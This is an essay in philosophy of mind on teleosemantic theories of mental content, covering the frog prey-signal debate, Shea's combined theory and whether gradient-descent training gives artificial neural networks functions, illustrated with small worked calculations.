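The bacterium illustrates the problem of deciding whether a state represents its near or distant cause. Dretske tries to solve this problem with learning, and Neander with clause 2. On Millikan's account, the frog's internal state represents the insect rather than the light reflected from it, because frogs are fed by insects and not by light. Her solution has the advantage of covering innate perception without needing an extra clause.

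A separate problem concerns properties that always occur together. Fodor imagined a place where every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. A frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, so its evolutionary history seems to fit both contents equally well. Artiga (2011) reports in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that the usual reply uses Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. There was selection *of* hearts that thump, but selection *for* pumping and not for thumping, because silent hearts that pumped would have done just as well. Similarly, frogs would have done just as well if the small, dark things had been equally nutritious beetles, so there was no selection for catching flies as such.

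Sober's distinction can separate properties that have always occurred together, but it doesn't single out one content. The frog snapped because its prey was small, dark and moving, and snapping benefited the frog because the prey was nutritious, so there was selection for both.

This leads to the problem of properties linked in one chain of selection. The problem would remain even if many small, dark, moving things were not food. Neander illustrates it with antelopes whose haemoglobin has changed shape. The new shape lets them take up more oxygen, so they can graze on higher ground with richer pasture, which makes them healthier and lets them have more young. Selection favoured the new shape for all these effects. Likewise, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small, dark, moving things, helping the frog catch them, and feeding the frog.

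Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013), shows why the benefits to the animal can't tell us which link in the chain is the content. Take the frog from the earlier example, which snaps 100 times at a cost of 1 unit each and catches 30 insects worth 10 units each. If its signal is an insect detector, it has 30 successes worth 9 units each and 70 false alarms that cost 1 unit each:

30 × 9 − 70 × 1 = 200

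If the signal is a detector of small, dark, moving things, all 100 signals are correct, and each is worth 2 units on average:

100 × 2 = 200

The second description makes the signal more accurate but each correct signal less valuable, and the total value is the same. Selection depends on the total value, so it can't favour either description.

### Verdicts on the frog

Neander responds by choosing the link that the visual system can detect, and Millikan chooses the one that the tongue mechanism needs. Nicholas Agar includes both, so the signal means *small, dark, moving frog food*.

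Martínez asks instead why the detectable properties and the useful ones occur together. He imagines a creature called Democritus, which grabs anything orange and round. Most such things around it are peaches. Peaches are orange, round and nutritious because they grow from other peaches, and the same process explains many other properties they share. Martínez takes the content to be the natural kind whose shared properties this process explains, so Democritus represents a peach and is wrong when an experimenter shows it a cardboard orange. In the frog's case, he thinks the content is something like *a fly*.

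The table compares these verdicts, along with Bergman's view that the signal has no single content. In the last column, damage to the frog's brain makes the signal fire at a large, pale grub that happens to be good to eat.

| | Content of the signal | Moving speck of dirt | Poisonous fly | Large, pale, edible grub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Error | Error | Correct |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct | Error |
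| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Error | Error | Error |
| Martínez | A fly | Error | Correct | Error |
| Bergman | No single content | Correct as *small, dark and moving*, wrong as *fly* and *food* | Wrong only as *food* | Correct only as *food* |

Neander thinks it strange to say that a healthy frog is wrong when it snaps at dirt, because its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she attributes these to learning and inference, which can lead to false conclusions even when done properly. Unlike Neander's view, Millikan's view that the frog is wrong explains why snapping at dirt does the frog no good.

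A drawback of Agar's content is that it makes the frog wrong about the grub even though the grub feeds it. Martínez's content works better for Democritus than for frogs, which eat many kinds of small animal. How flies reproduce explains why flies are both dark and nutritious, but not why beetles are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Artiga has extended the approach to representations that don't refer to natural kinds.

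### Is indeterminacy harmless?

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, doubts that we need to choose a single content for the frog's signal. He compares the signal to a vague word like "bald". There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but the word is still useful, and applying it to a man with a full head of hair is wrong. Kripke's problem about addition is much more serious, because there any future use of a word could count as correct. The frog's signal is more like "bald", since its possible contents form a short list, from what the frog can detect to what benefits it. Nobody thinks the signal represents distant helicopters. A talking frog that heard a sentence indeterminate between *there is a fly over there* and *there is a small, dark, moving thing over there* would still know where to aim.

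This shows only that indeterminacy would be tolerable. Bergman's positive argument starts from the fact that philosophers can't agree even on which content a good theory should assign to the frog's signal. Some want a content that explains the frog's behaviour, and others want one that reflects what the frog can tell apart. He thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the signal has several contents, each of which explains something different.

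Long disagreement is weak evidence by itself, since philosophers also disagree about questions that probably have one answer. But Bergman can also point out that his view loses no explanations. On his view, when a frog snaps at dirt, its signal is false as a signal of food, which explains why the frog stays hungry. The signal is also true as a signal of something small, dark and moving, which explains why we find nothing wrong with the frog's brain. His view does give up the idea that every signal is simply true or false.

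In 2024 Bergman changed his mind about the comparison and concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. He now defends indeterminate theories by judging them by the same standards as any other theory of content. In his view, a theory should account for the contents that people assign, including conflicting ones, and explain how content can set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour and accompany information about the world. He thinks that indeterminate versions of teleosemantics can do all this.

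It would be much worse if human thoughts were indeterminate in the same way. Someone who sees a speck of dirt drift past can think that it is small, dark and moving, and also that it is not food. If her concept of food and her concept of small, dark, moving things both had the same possible contents as the frog's signal, we could not explain how these thoughts differ. Bergman argues that the problem doesn't extend to such thoughts, because even a simple version of teleosemantics gives determinate contents to states that take part in inference. The frog's signal takes part in no inferences, and the frog has no other state that could represent something as small, dark and moving but not food.

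## Shea's combined theory, and how strict the criteria should be

A frog's prey signal leads almost directly to a snap. In most brains, many signals affect one another before the animal acts, so it is harder to say which causes or effects of a signal settle its content. Shea designed his theory for such brains. It considers both what causes a state and how the state is used, and it covers the states that scientists mention when they explain how animals see, reach for things and find their way. Shea leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious experiences, which he thinks may get their contents in other ways. He gives little weight to intuitions about content, because he sees no reason why they should be reliable for, say, activity in the visual cortex. He judges a theory of content by whether it shows how content helps to explain behaviour.

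### Task functions

Correct representation can explain an animal's success only if something counts as success. Shea uses the term "task functions" for the outcomes that count. Such an outcome must be robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. It must also have been stabilised, either because selection favoured it, because learning reinforced it, or because it helped keep the individual organism alive. An outcome that the system was deliberately designed to produce doesn't need such a history.

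Reaching for an object meets both conditions. In experiments, people still touch a target that moves while their eyes jump to a new position, even if they don't notice the move. When they put on goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they miss at first but soon learn to hit the target again.

Neither condition is enough by itself. A machine that formed by accident might go reliably to one spot on a workbench until a fault made it go just as reliably to another. If going to the first spot never helped keep the machine running, we would have no reason to call the change a failure. Conversely, a process can stabilise an outcome that the system produces in response to only one kind of input, but Shea thinks that calling this representation adds little to the explanation. In nature the two conditions tend to occur together, because animals that can get food in many circumstances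 are more likely to survive, and learning lets them get it in still more.

### The relation that explains success

Shea illustrates his account of content with an imaginary robot that moves along a line. One of its internal registers, *r*, rises with the robot's distance from the start of the line. Another, *t*, took on a fixed value when the robot happened to recharge at a power source. The robot calculates

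δ = *t* − *r*

and moves at a velocity proportional to δ. Suppose that the power source is at 10 metres. At 4 metres, δ is 6 and the robot moves forwards. At 13 metres, δ is −3 and it moves back. It stops when δ is 0. Recharging has kept the robot going, and it can get to the power source from many starting points, so getting there is a task function.

The register *r* carries information about the robot's position, but also about the state of its sensors and, if there is a lamp at one end of the line, about the brightness of the light. Shea chooses the information that explains the robot's success most directly, which he calls "unmediated explanatory information". Brightness helps to explain how the robot reaches the power source only because it correlates with position, whereas position explains this without any further correlation. So *r* represents the robot's position, and δ represents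 its distance from the power source. A rough test is to ask which correlation would help the robot most if strengthened and harm it most if weakened.

Suppose a fault makes *r* too high by 3. The robot will stop at 7 metres, where *r* is 10. The misrepresentation explains both why the robot fails and why it stops three metres short.

For the frog, Shea's rule favours a content closer to Millikan's than to Neander's. The correlation between the frog's signal and nutritious flying things explains why frogs survived, while the correlation with small, dark things explains it only if we add that such things are often nutritious. This result depends on trying to explain the frog's success at the task rather than how it processes the image.

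### Doing without a consumer

Millikan and Papineau need to identify the consumer of a state before they can say what the state represents. Shea prefers a theory that doesn't require this, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible in a brain. He treats the whole organism as performing the task and assigns contents to its internal components together, choosing the set of relations that jointly explains its success. Loops then cause no special difficulty, because no component has to get its content before the others do. It also isn't a problem if one signal has several uses. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, the signal that drives the animal forwards also cancels a reflex that would otherwise resist the pressure on its front end.

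Shea's best example is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. They showed macaques a patch of moving red and green dots, along with a symbol that indicated whether to judge the main colour or the main direction of movement. The monkeys answered by looking at a red circle on one side of the screen or a green circle on the other. Suppose the red circle is on the left, and most of the dots are red but moving to the right. The monkey should look left if the symbol indicates colour and right if it indicates motion.

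Recordings and a computer model suggest that one network in the prefrontal cortex gathers evidence about colour and motion on every trial, and that the symbol determines which of the two drives the choice. The monkey's task function is to get the juice given for a correct answer. On Shea's account, one aspect of the network's activity represents the main colour, another represents the main direction, and a separate state represents which of them will bring juice.

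We could instead treat all this activity as a single input to a consumer that controls the eyes. The input's content would then be something like *looking left will bring juice*. This isn't wrong, but it leaves out how the monkey works out the answer, so it doesn't explain why a mistake about colour would spoil the monkey's choice on colour trials but not on motion trials.

The content is still somewhat indeterminate, because the same activity might represent either that most of the dots are red or that the moving surface is mostly red. Both contents explain the monkey's success equally well, and Shea thinks a theory should leave the question open in such cases.

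### Planning with place cells

In Shea's other kind of case, a structural correspondence explains success. His example is the rat's place cells. As the rat explores, each cell comes to activate the cells for neighbouring places. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. They also fire in sequences that match a route it is about to take, often to a place where it has eaten before or has seen food.

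The evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. In most models activity spreads through the whole network at once, but Shea supposes, for simplicity, that the rat runs through several sequences and follows the shortest. Imagine that the rat is at *A* and the food is at *F*. The sequence *A*–*B*–*F* is shorter than *A*–*C*–*D*–*F*, so the rat goes by way of *B*. This works because cells are linked when the places they stand for are near each other. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are cells for the places *x*₁ and *x*₂, then a link between *v*₁ and *v*₂ represents that *x*₁ is near *x*₂. If someone has since built a wall between *B* and *F*, the link between the cells for *B* and *F* may lead the rat into a dead end.

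The information that each cell carries while the rat is moving determines which place the cell represents, and the structural correspondence determines what the links represent. This also solves the problem of the row of five villages, where we could not tell from the distances alone which end was north. If a cell fires when the animal is in the northernmost village, it represents that village.

Shea combines two kinds of relation with four sources of function to get eight sets of conditions, each of which he considers sufficient for content. He doesn't claim that they are the only ones.

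### Piccinini's version without selection

Piccinini also combines information with function, but he uses the goal-contribution account of function that he developed with Maley. Roughly, a state represents a condition if it has the function of tracking that condition and guiding the organism's behaviour accordingly. Place cells have this function because they regularly help rats survive, whether or not natural selection favoured them for doing so.

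Shea has two objections to defining functions by what an outcome would do or will do. First, almost any behaviour would help an animal survive in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. Second, future benefits cannot explain why an animal behaves as it does now. The first objection has little force against Piccinini, who counts only regular contributions. The second matters only if a function has to explain why something is there, as it does on the selected-effect theory.

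The two accounts differ when an animal learns to do something that doesn't help it survive or reproduce. For example, a rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. On Shea's account, learning makes pressing the lever a task function, so a rat that misjudges the lever's position has failed at something. On Piccinini's account, pressing the lever has no function unless pleasure is one of the rat's goals. He can still say that the rat misrepresents where the lever is, because vision regularly helps rats. But he would find it harder to say that a state misrepresents if the rat acquired it only for pressing the lever.

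### Representations and mere relays

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state has to do to count as a representation. He calls this the job description challenge. Responding reliably to one thing and causing another isn't enough, since any link in a causal chain does that.

Shea discusses Ramsey's example of a rifle. Squeezing the trigger moves the firing pin, which ignites the primer and fires the bullet. The pin's movement correlates with the squeeze, and the designer intended its effect on the cartridge. On a teleosemantic theory that accepted design functions, the cartridge could therefore count as a consumer, and the pin's movement could have the content *the trigger has been pressed, fire a bullet*. But we learn nothing from attributing this content that we didn't already know from the mechanics.

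It is much more plausible that maps do a job of their own. Pain and Mann (2024) report in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* that Paweł Gładziejewski takes maps as his standard because they represent something, guide their users, can do so in a detachable way, and let their users discover errors. Place cells resemble maps in at least two of these respects, since their firing sequences guide the rat and can occur while it is away from the places they represent.

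States that only carry information have a weaker claim to be representations, because the firing pin carries information too. Here Shea relies on robustness. The rifle has one kind of input and one chain of events, so an explanation that mentions content just repeats the causal one. Shea's robot gets to the power source from many starting points by many different movements. If we described each journey separately, we would miss that in all of them the robot keeps reducing its distance from the power source. Shea also denies that bacteria that swim along magnetic field lines have representations, at least as philosophers usually describe these bacteria, because the field simply turns them and so determines where they go.

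### A plant and a thermostat

Tyler Burge objects in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that teleosemantics makes representation far too common. Even very simple organisms have sensors that were shaped by selection and can fail to perform their function. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) quote Burge's view that biological explanations of sensing and function differ in type from psychological explanations, which centre on accuracy. Burge thinks perception begins with constancies, such as the ability to see a door as the same shape as it swings open and its image on the retina changes.

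To see how far Shea's robustness condition answers this, imagine a plant that closes its flowers in the evening. Selection has favoured closing because it keeps dew off the pollen. Suppose first that only a drop in temperature below 10 degrees triggers the internal signal to close. The signal occurs at both 9 and 8 degrees, but Shea does not count such small differences as different inputs if the mechanism treats them alike, so closing is not robust. We can explain the closing just by saying that cold triggers the signal and the signal closes the flowers.

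Now suppose fading light can trigger the same signal. Shea counts temperature and light as different inputs, so if the flowers can also close in wind and rain, closing meets both parts of the robustness condition. The signal correlates with cold, dim light and the approach of night, but the approach of night most directly explains why closing protected the pollen. So the signal seems to represent that night is coming, and it would misrepresent if an eclipse triggered it at noon.

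The extra cue does give us something to explain. Cold and dim light matter because both are signs of night, and we would miss this if we described the two causal chains separately. But adding a cue seems a very small change to separate a plant that represents nothing from one that represents the approach of night. Burge would probably not accept that the second plant represents anything, since responding to either of two cues is much less than a perceptual constancy.

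Shea can reply that robustness comes in degrees, and that content explains more when behaviour is more robust. This is a sensible reply about the plant, but it gives up a sharp boundary. Very simple organisms may also meet the criteria. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight until it detects a rise in any of several harmful chemicals, then tumbles into a new direction, so its movement away from danger plausibly counts as robust. And because Shea offers only sufficient conditions, he can't conclude that the plant with one cue represents nothing just because it fails to meet them.

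Thermostats are harder to classify. A simple one contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating at 19 degrees. It keeps the room warm whether or not a window is open, so the outcome is robust across external conditions. But it fails the other half of the condition, because it has only one kind of input and always responds to it in the same way.

A more elaborate thermostat might subtract the room's temperature from the chosen one and set the heating in proportion to the difference. Shea's robot performs the same calculation with positions instead of temperatures. If the robot's registers represent something, it is hard to see why the thermostat's don't. The thermostat's contents would be derived, since its functions come from its designers' intentions, but they would still be contents. Shea admits that even his robot is not very robust, and that content therefore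 adds little to an explanation of what it does.

### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks scientists can explain what a brain computes without a theory of this kind. One of her examples is the Tunisian desert ant, which can return to its nest from any point on its search for food. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, its displacement from the nest is (30, 40). The vector that leads home is (−30, −40), which has a length of √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres. On Egan's view, the ant's internal states represent the numbers or vectors that are the inputs and outputs of this calculation. The calculation itself has nothing to do with ants or nests, and another system could use it for something else.

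To explain how the ant gets home, we have to add facts about its surroundings, for example that one of the numbers corresponds to metres walked east. We might then say that the ant represents its nest as 50 metres to the south-west. In her wider work, Egan calls this sort of content a gloss. We choose it because it connects the mathematics with the ability we wanted to understand, and other interests might lead us to choose a different gloss.

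Shea agrees that we can always describe the internal process without mentioning content. But he bases content on the relations that causally explain success, and these relations exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. If the ant's final state didn't correspond to the way home, the ant would get lost. Egan can accept this and still refuse to call the relation content, so part of the disagreement is about the word "content". Her view is most attractive where several relations explain success equally well, as with the monkey's dots, because we can then choose whichever description suits our purpose. Where one relation clearly explains success better than the others, Shea has good reason to say that we have discovered the content rather than chosen it.

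### Does function yield content at all?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that animals have internal states that respond to things and guide action, and that these states can fail to do so. They deny that such states have content, and they call the difficulty of explaining content in naturalistic terms the "hard problem of content". On their view, a state can have the function of guiding a frog's tongue towards a fly without having the function of representing that a fly is there. They think only minds that take part in social practices have content.

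Mann and Pain find two requirements for content in this objection. A state must be able to be true or false, and it must represent a thing in a particular way, as the names "Clark Kent" and "Superman" present one man in two ways. Hutto and Myin argue that biological functions can't meet either requirement.

Mann and Pain accept the first requirement and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. They agree with Hutto and Myin that correlation doesn't amount to content, but on Millikan's theory a bee's dance is also supposed to correspond to a place with nectar, and the dance is false if there is no nectar there. Mann and Pain reject the second requirement. Philosophers introduced the idea of ways of presenting things partly to explain how somebody can be surprised to learn that Clark Kent is Superman, and Millikan explains this without it.

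The first reply won't persuade everybody, since Hutto and Myin already accept that a signal can fail to match the world. But they need to say what falsity is, beyond a mismatch that explains why the behaviour failed. There is obviously more to explain when people state their beliefs and argue about them, but it is much less clear what else we need in order to explain a rat that sets off in the wrong direction.

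Mann and Pain also concede that the objection may apply to theories that build content out of correlation and function, such as Neander's. It does not seem to apply to Shea's theory, even though his robot's contents begin as correlations, because he selects a correlation by how it explains success. The robot's register therefore has something it ought to match, just as the bee's dance does.

### An ambiguous term

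Favela and Machery took the uncertainty they found among researchers as a reason to reform or abandon the concept of representation. In a paper featured on the Brains Blog, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa (2026) argue instead that the concept of neuronal representation is ambiguous but not defective, and that its ambiguity is a sign of a science in progress.

Shea's theory gives some support to this view, since it already allows several kinds of representation. Pain and Mann likewise think philosophers should describe the various notions of content that scientists use instead of looking for a single one. They apply this to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to improve its models of the world. They propose that the models represent by structural resemblance, while the predictions and error signals get their contents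 as Millikan describes.

An ambiguous term can still mislead people. A neuroscientist who says a cell represents edges may mean only that its firing correlates with edges, or also that the animal relies on this correlation to see.

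## Does gradient descent give a network functions?

Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation by appeal to functions, and an animal's brain gets its functions from natural selection and perhaps from learning. An artificial neural network has no ancestors in the ordinary sense, but training changed its weights step by step in whatever direction lowered its error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually allow functions to come from natural selection or from "some other similar process". So we need to know whether training is similar enough to natural selection.

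Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Sets of weights that reduce error are more likely to be retained, much as traits that raise fitness are more likely to persist. They think the crucial difference is that mutations are random, while training adjusts weights towards lower error. They say this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a clear goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

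Variants probably don't have to arise randomly for selection to give them functions, since Neander's definition of a function places no condition on where variants come from. But the selected-effect theory requires that there were variants, that some of them lasted or reproduced better than others, and that one of their effects explains why. Training could fail to meet any of these conditions.

### One update

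A network with a single weight is enough to show what happens. It multiplies its input *x* by the weight *w* to get a prediction, and its error is the square of the difference between the prediction and a target *t*. Let *x* be 2, *t* be 3 and *w* be 0.5. The prediction is 1 and the error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as *w* rises, is

∂*E*/∂*w* = 2*x*(*wx* − *t*) = 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8

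With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9. The prediction is now 1.8 and the error has fallen to 1.44.

The weight changed because of its effect on the error, which seems to be part of what having a function requires. But the program didn't select it from a set of competing weights, and the value 0.9 had not yet affected anything when the program set the weight to it.

A program could instead make three copies of the network with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, measure their errors (7.84, 4 and 1.44), and delete all but the best. It would then make random variations on the survivor and repeat the process. This program would also arrive at 0.9, but it is much closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the weight is there because it produced a smaller error than the weights that were deleted.

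### Were there any rivals?

The two procedures are similar because gradient descent moves the weight just as a comparison of two nearby variants would, but without making the variants. We could have found the gradient at 0.5 by testing two real variants, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Their errors are 4.84 and 3.24, so the error changes by −1.6 over a distance of 0.2, which again gives a gradient of −8.

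Someone could argue from this that merely possible alternatives are enough for something to have a function. No one appears to have defended this argument in print, and it conflicts with the usual form of the theory, which requires alternatives that actually arose.

Some fine-tuning does involve real rivals, meaning alternatives that were actually produced and did worse. *Learning and Selection* (2008), a paper on whether learning can supply the functions that teleosemantics needs, takes operant conditioning to be the kind of learning that looks most like selection. A pigeon in a box scratches the floor, pecks a button and does various other things. Pecking the button brings food, so the pigeon does it more often. In one common form of fine-tuning, a language model similarly produces several responses to a question, people or other models rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated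 ones more likely.

Pre-training is harder to classify. *Learning and Selection* contrasts the pigeon with someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France. The reader may never have considered any other country, so she acquires her belief without discarding alternatives. The paper concludes that this is definitely not selection.

A language model that trains on the same sentence does have alternatives, because it gives every possible next word some probability. Suppose the correct next word is "France", and the model gives "France" a probability of 0.4 and "Spain" 0.1. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, the gradient for the score of "France" is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 and the gradient for the score of "Spain" is 0.1. Training therefore raises the score of "France" and lowers the score of "Spain".

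Pre-training might count as selection on Mann and Pain's (2022) account. *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle* says that a trained rat's disposition to press a lever has proliferated if it has become more likely to occur than other possible dispositions. But the rat pressed the lever and got food, whereas the training text gave the model the right answer without the model first trying a wrong one, such as "Spain", and failing. Some psychologists distinguish selectional theories of learning from instructional ones, and pre-training looks more like instruction.

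### Copying and lasting

The philosopher of biology David Hull and two colleagues defined selection as repeated cycles of replication, variation and interaction with the environment, in which the interaction makes some variants replicate more than others. *Learning and Selection* adopts this definition but allows less exact copying. It sets three conditions that any copy must meet:

- the copy and the original have some properties in common
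- the original causes the copy to exist
- the copy would not have had some of those properties if the original had not had them

Successive versions of a network seem to meet all three conditions. After one update, a large network is almost the same as before, and it has most of its features because the previous version had them. But each version has exactly one successor, so the network can change a good deal over many updates without any line of descent outgrowing another. On this strict account, an ordinary run of gradient descent therefore isn't selection. The paper discusses only people and animals, and nobody appears to have defended this extension to artificial networks in print either.

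Mann and Pain are less strict. They say the relation between learning and natural selection is unsettled, and that teleosemantics requires only that the two be similar in some way that matters for explaining behaviour. The rat's training meets their standard because it retained one disposition over others, even though the rat had no offspring.

Garson also accepts retention without reproduction, provided that the members of a population affect one another by using a common resource. Weights may meet this condition. Suppose a network's prediction is 2*u* + *v*, the target is 3, and both weights start at 0. Gradient descent takes *u* to 1.2 and *v* to 0.6. Without *u*, *v* would have risen to 3. Once one weight has removed some of the error, that error can no longer make the other weight grow, just as food eaten by one animal is no longer available to another.

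The comparison is my own extension of Garson's theory. A weakness is that both weights are still there at the end of training, so neither has outlasted the other. If training retains anything selectively, it retains particular weight values, or mechanisms that depend on many values, but not the weights themselves.

### Why a weight has its value

Training comes much closer to meeting the condition that an effect must explain the retention. If we continue to train the one-weight network, *w* approaches 1.5, where the prediction is exactly 3 and the gradient is 0. If something moves *w* up to 1.6, the next gradient is 0.8 and the weight moves back to 1.56. Real training constantly disturbs weights in this way, because each step usually uses a different small batch of examples. The weight therefore stays near 1.5 because other values produce more error. Natural selection similarly maintains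 a trait by removing animals with harmful mutations, although training corrects the weight itself.

Other weights last without any such explanation. If we add a weight *z* whose input is 0 in every training example, its gradient is always 2 × 0 × (prediction − target) = 0, however large the error. If *z* starts at 0.7, it will still be 0.7 after a million updates. It has lasted, but not because of anything it did, so it has no selected-effect function.

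Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.99 before subtracting the usual correction, *z* falls from 0.7 to about 0.26 after 100 steps and to almost zero after 1,000. The useful weight *w* settles at about 1.46, where the decay balances the correction. Weight decay makes training more like selective retention, because a value far from zero tends to fade unless it helps reduce the error.

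This can matter for whole mechanisms as well as single weights. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its examples. Later it learned to calculate the answers by placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there, a method that also works for new sums.

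If both mechanisms were present for a while, they competed within one network. But the memorised answers were already right on the training examples, so accuracy on those examples can't fully explain why the circle method replaced memorisation. It may have done so because it needed smaller weights, which weight decay favours. Its success on new sums can't be the reason, because training never measured that.

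The theory's answer therefore depends on which of its conditions we treat as essential. If functions require real competition, ordinary pre-training doesn't provide them. But the theory is attractive mainly because it explains why a part is there by what the part does, and because it allows the part to malfunction. Both features also apply to trained networks. If a memory fault changes *w* from 1.5 to 0, the network will predict 0, and its history still gives us a reason to say that the weight is failing to do what training kept it for. I think it is therefore reasonable to say that training gives functions to the parts it shapes, though this extends the biological notion.

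### By-products

A heart's thump is a by-product of its pumping, and training has by-products too. We can see one by giving the one-weight network a second example, with an input of 1 and a target of 0. When *w* is 0.5, the prediction for this example is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The two gradients add up to −7, so the weight rises to 0.85. The error on the first example falls from 4 to 1.69, but the error on the second rises from 0.25 to about 0.72. The weight rose because this reduced the first error, despite increasing the second, so making the second prediction worse is a by-product and not the weight's function.

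An unwanted effect is not necessarily a by-product. Suppose a network learns to recognise cows from photographs in which they nearly always stand on grass. A hidden unit might come to respond to grass because this lowers the error. The engineers did not want this response, but it explains why training kept the weights that produce it. If the unit would also respond to a green jumper, and no jumper appeared in the training photographs, that response is a by-product. Any information about the camera that passes through the early layers without affecting the output is also a by-product.

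We can study a network's training history in much more detail than an animal's evolutionary history. If the engineers saved the training examples and enough versions of the network, they can calculate which examples pushed a weight up or down. Nobody can do this for the frogs that first evolved a prey detector. But we can't use the record to separate two properties that always occurred together and affected the network in the same way, so some indeterminacy remains.

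### Whose success?

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that training can supply the history that teleosemantics requires. Their general condition is that a state must have been selected because the information it carried helped the system persist or reproduce. It is hard to see how a network could meet this condition literally, since a network that answers correctly, unlike a rat that finds food, doesn't become more likely to survive as a result.

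When they apply the condition to language models, Coelho Mollo and Millière say instead that internal states persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters to success in the task. In this version, the thing that persists is a part of the system, and the training objective determines what counts as success. Shea's theory allows something similar, since learning can stabilise an outcome that does nothing for an animal's survival, such as pressing a lever that stimulates its brain.

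Neander's definition of function requires a contribution to inclusive fitness, and a network has no inclusive fitness. But this requirement also excludes much of what a rat learns in its lifetime from having functions, so anyone who holds that learning confers functions directly has already dropped the requirement.

A remaining worry is that the network's goals belong to people, not to the network. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, compares a language model to a PID controller. This common device might keep an oven at a steady temperature by reacting to the difference between the actual and desired temperatures. People choose its internal settings because they guide successful behaviour, and Kryszak points out that in both cases a human judges the success. He also asks why such research leaves out everything that equips even the simplest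 bug to play "the game of life".

Artificial selection in animals suggests a reply. A breeder who selects dogs for speed can make large hearts common in the breed, because they help dogs run, without knowing anything about hearts. Similarly, the engineers who train a network choose how to measure error but not what its hidden units will respond to. An engineer who sets a controller by hand does choose each setting. If she used gradient descent instead, the settings would have functions for the same reason a network's weights do. That seems acceptable, because having a function is not enough to make something a representation.

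*Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces the purposes further back. Gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. A reader's comment on the essay distinguishes original content, which no other content brought about, from intrinsic content, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. A network's contents can't be original, because they result partly from the thoughts of the people who set up its training. They could still be intrinsic, because the history of the weights doesn't depend on what anyone now thinks about them. This answers the objection that any content would exist only in users' interpretations, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that success has to matter to the system itself.

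### Functions from design

A corkscrew has the function of pulling corks because somebody made it for that, and Shea accepts deliberate design as one source of functions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies this idea to language models, arguing that their designers intended them to produce true sentences relevant to users' questions. This gives the models a proper function, so their sentences can be true or false. A thermostat's display can likewise be true, although the thermostat has no intentions.

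This is plausible for a whole model, but the designers had no intentions about particular hidden units. An example from the same essay might help. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account and receive automatic messages from their bank. Each message that begins "Samuel" is about one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind, because the general intentions of the programmers and employees are enough to make it about him.

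In the bank's case, though, somebody wrote a program that connects each message to one customer's record, whereas nobody writes a rule that connects a hidden unit to cats. A network's designers may intend training to produce whatever internal states are useful. That intention might give every useful state the function of helping, but it doesn't specify what each one is supposed to do.

Shea's theory requires a function only for the outcome that the whole system produces, and then assigns contents to the parts by how they explain the system's success. So a design function for the whole network could be enough to give its parts contents, even if no part has a function of its own.

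A network's intended function can also differ from the one its training would give it. Suppose an engineer wants the one-weight network to predict 3 when the input is 2, but types 5 as the target by mistake. Gradient descent takes the weight to 2.5, and the network predicts 5. That prediction is an error if the network's function comes from her intention, but a success if it comes from training. Large models provide less clear-cut versions of this case, because designers may want true answers while raters reward answers that merely sound convincing.

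Design functions make a network's content depend on human intentions. The theory isn't circular as long as it explains the designers' intentions some other way, for example by natural selection and learning. But two networks with the same weights and the same training could have different functions if one engineer wanted a truthful assistant and the other wanted a realistic imitation of internet forums. Training-based functions avoid this result, since a given measure of error has the same effect on the weights whatever the reasons for choosing it. Mallory treats the role of intentions in fixing what an artefact is for as one of the debates that teleosemanticists have to address when they apply their theory to neural networks.

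### Weights and activations

Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea of selection to weights, but they think the activations represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that useful internal states persist through training. Strictly speaking, the weights' capacity to produce those states persists, since only the weights last from one input to the next.

*Learning and Selection* considers a similar problem about beliefs. If you call the same belief to mind in two different years, the second occurrence doesn't seem to be a copy of the first, because the same lasting state produces both. The paper compares them to two red blood cells from the same bone marrow, the later of which does not descend from the earlier. Two activations produced by the same weights seem to be related in the same way.

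The comparison isn't conclusive, as the paper points out. Your mother's heart did not directly produce yours either, yet the two hearts belong to one lineage. An activation can also influence later ones during training. In the gradient 2*x*(*wx* − *t*), the *x* may be the activation of an earlier unit, so it helps determine how the weight changes and what the network will compute next time. One could try to build lineages of activations this way, but they would end when training ended, and most of the activations that interest users occur after that.

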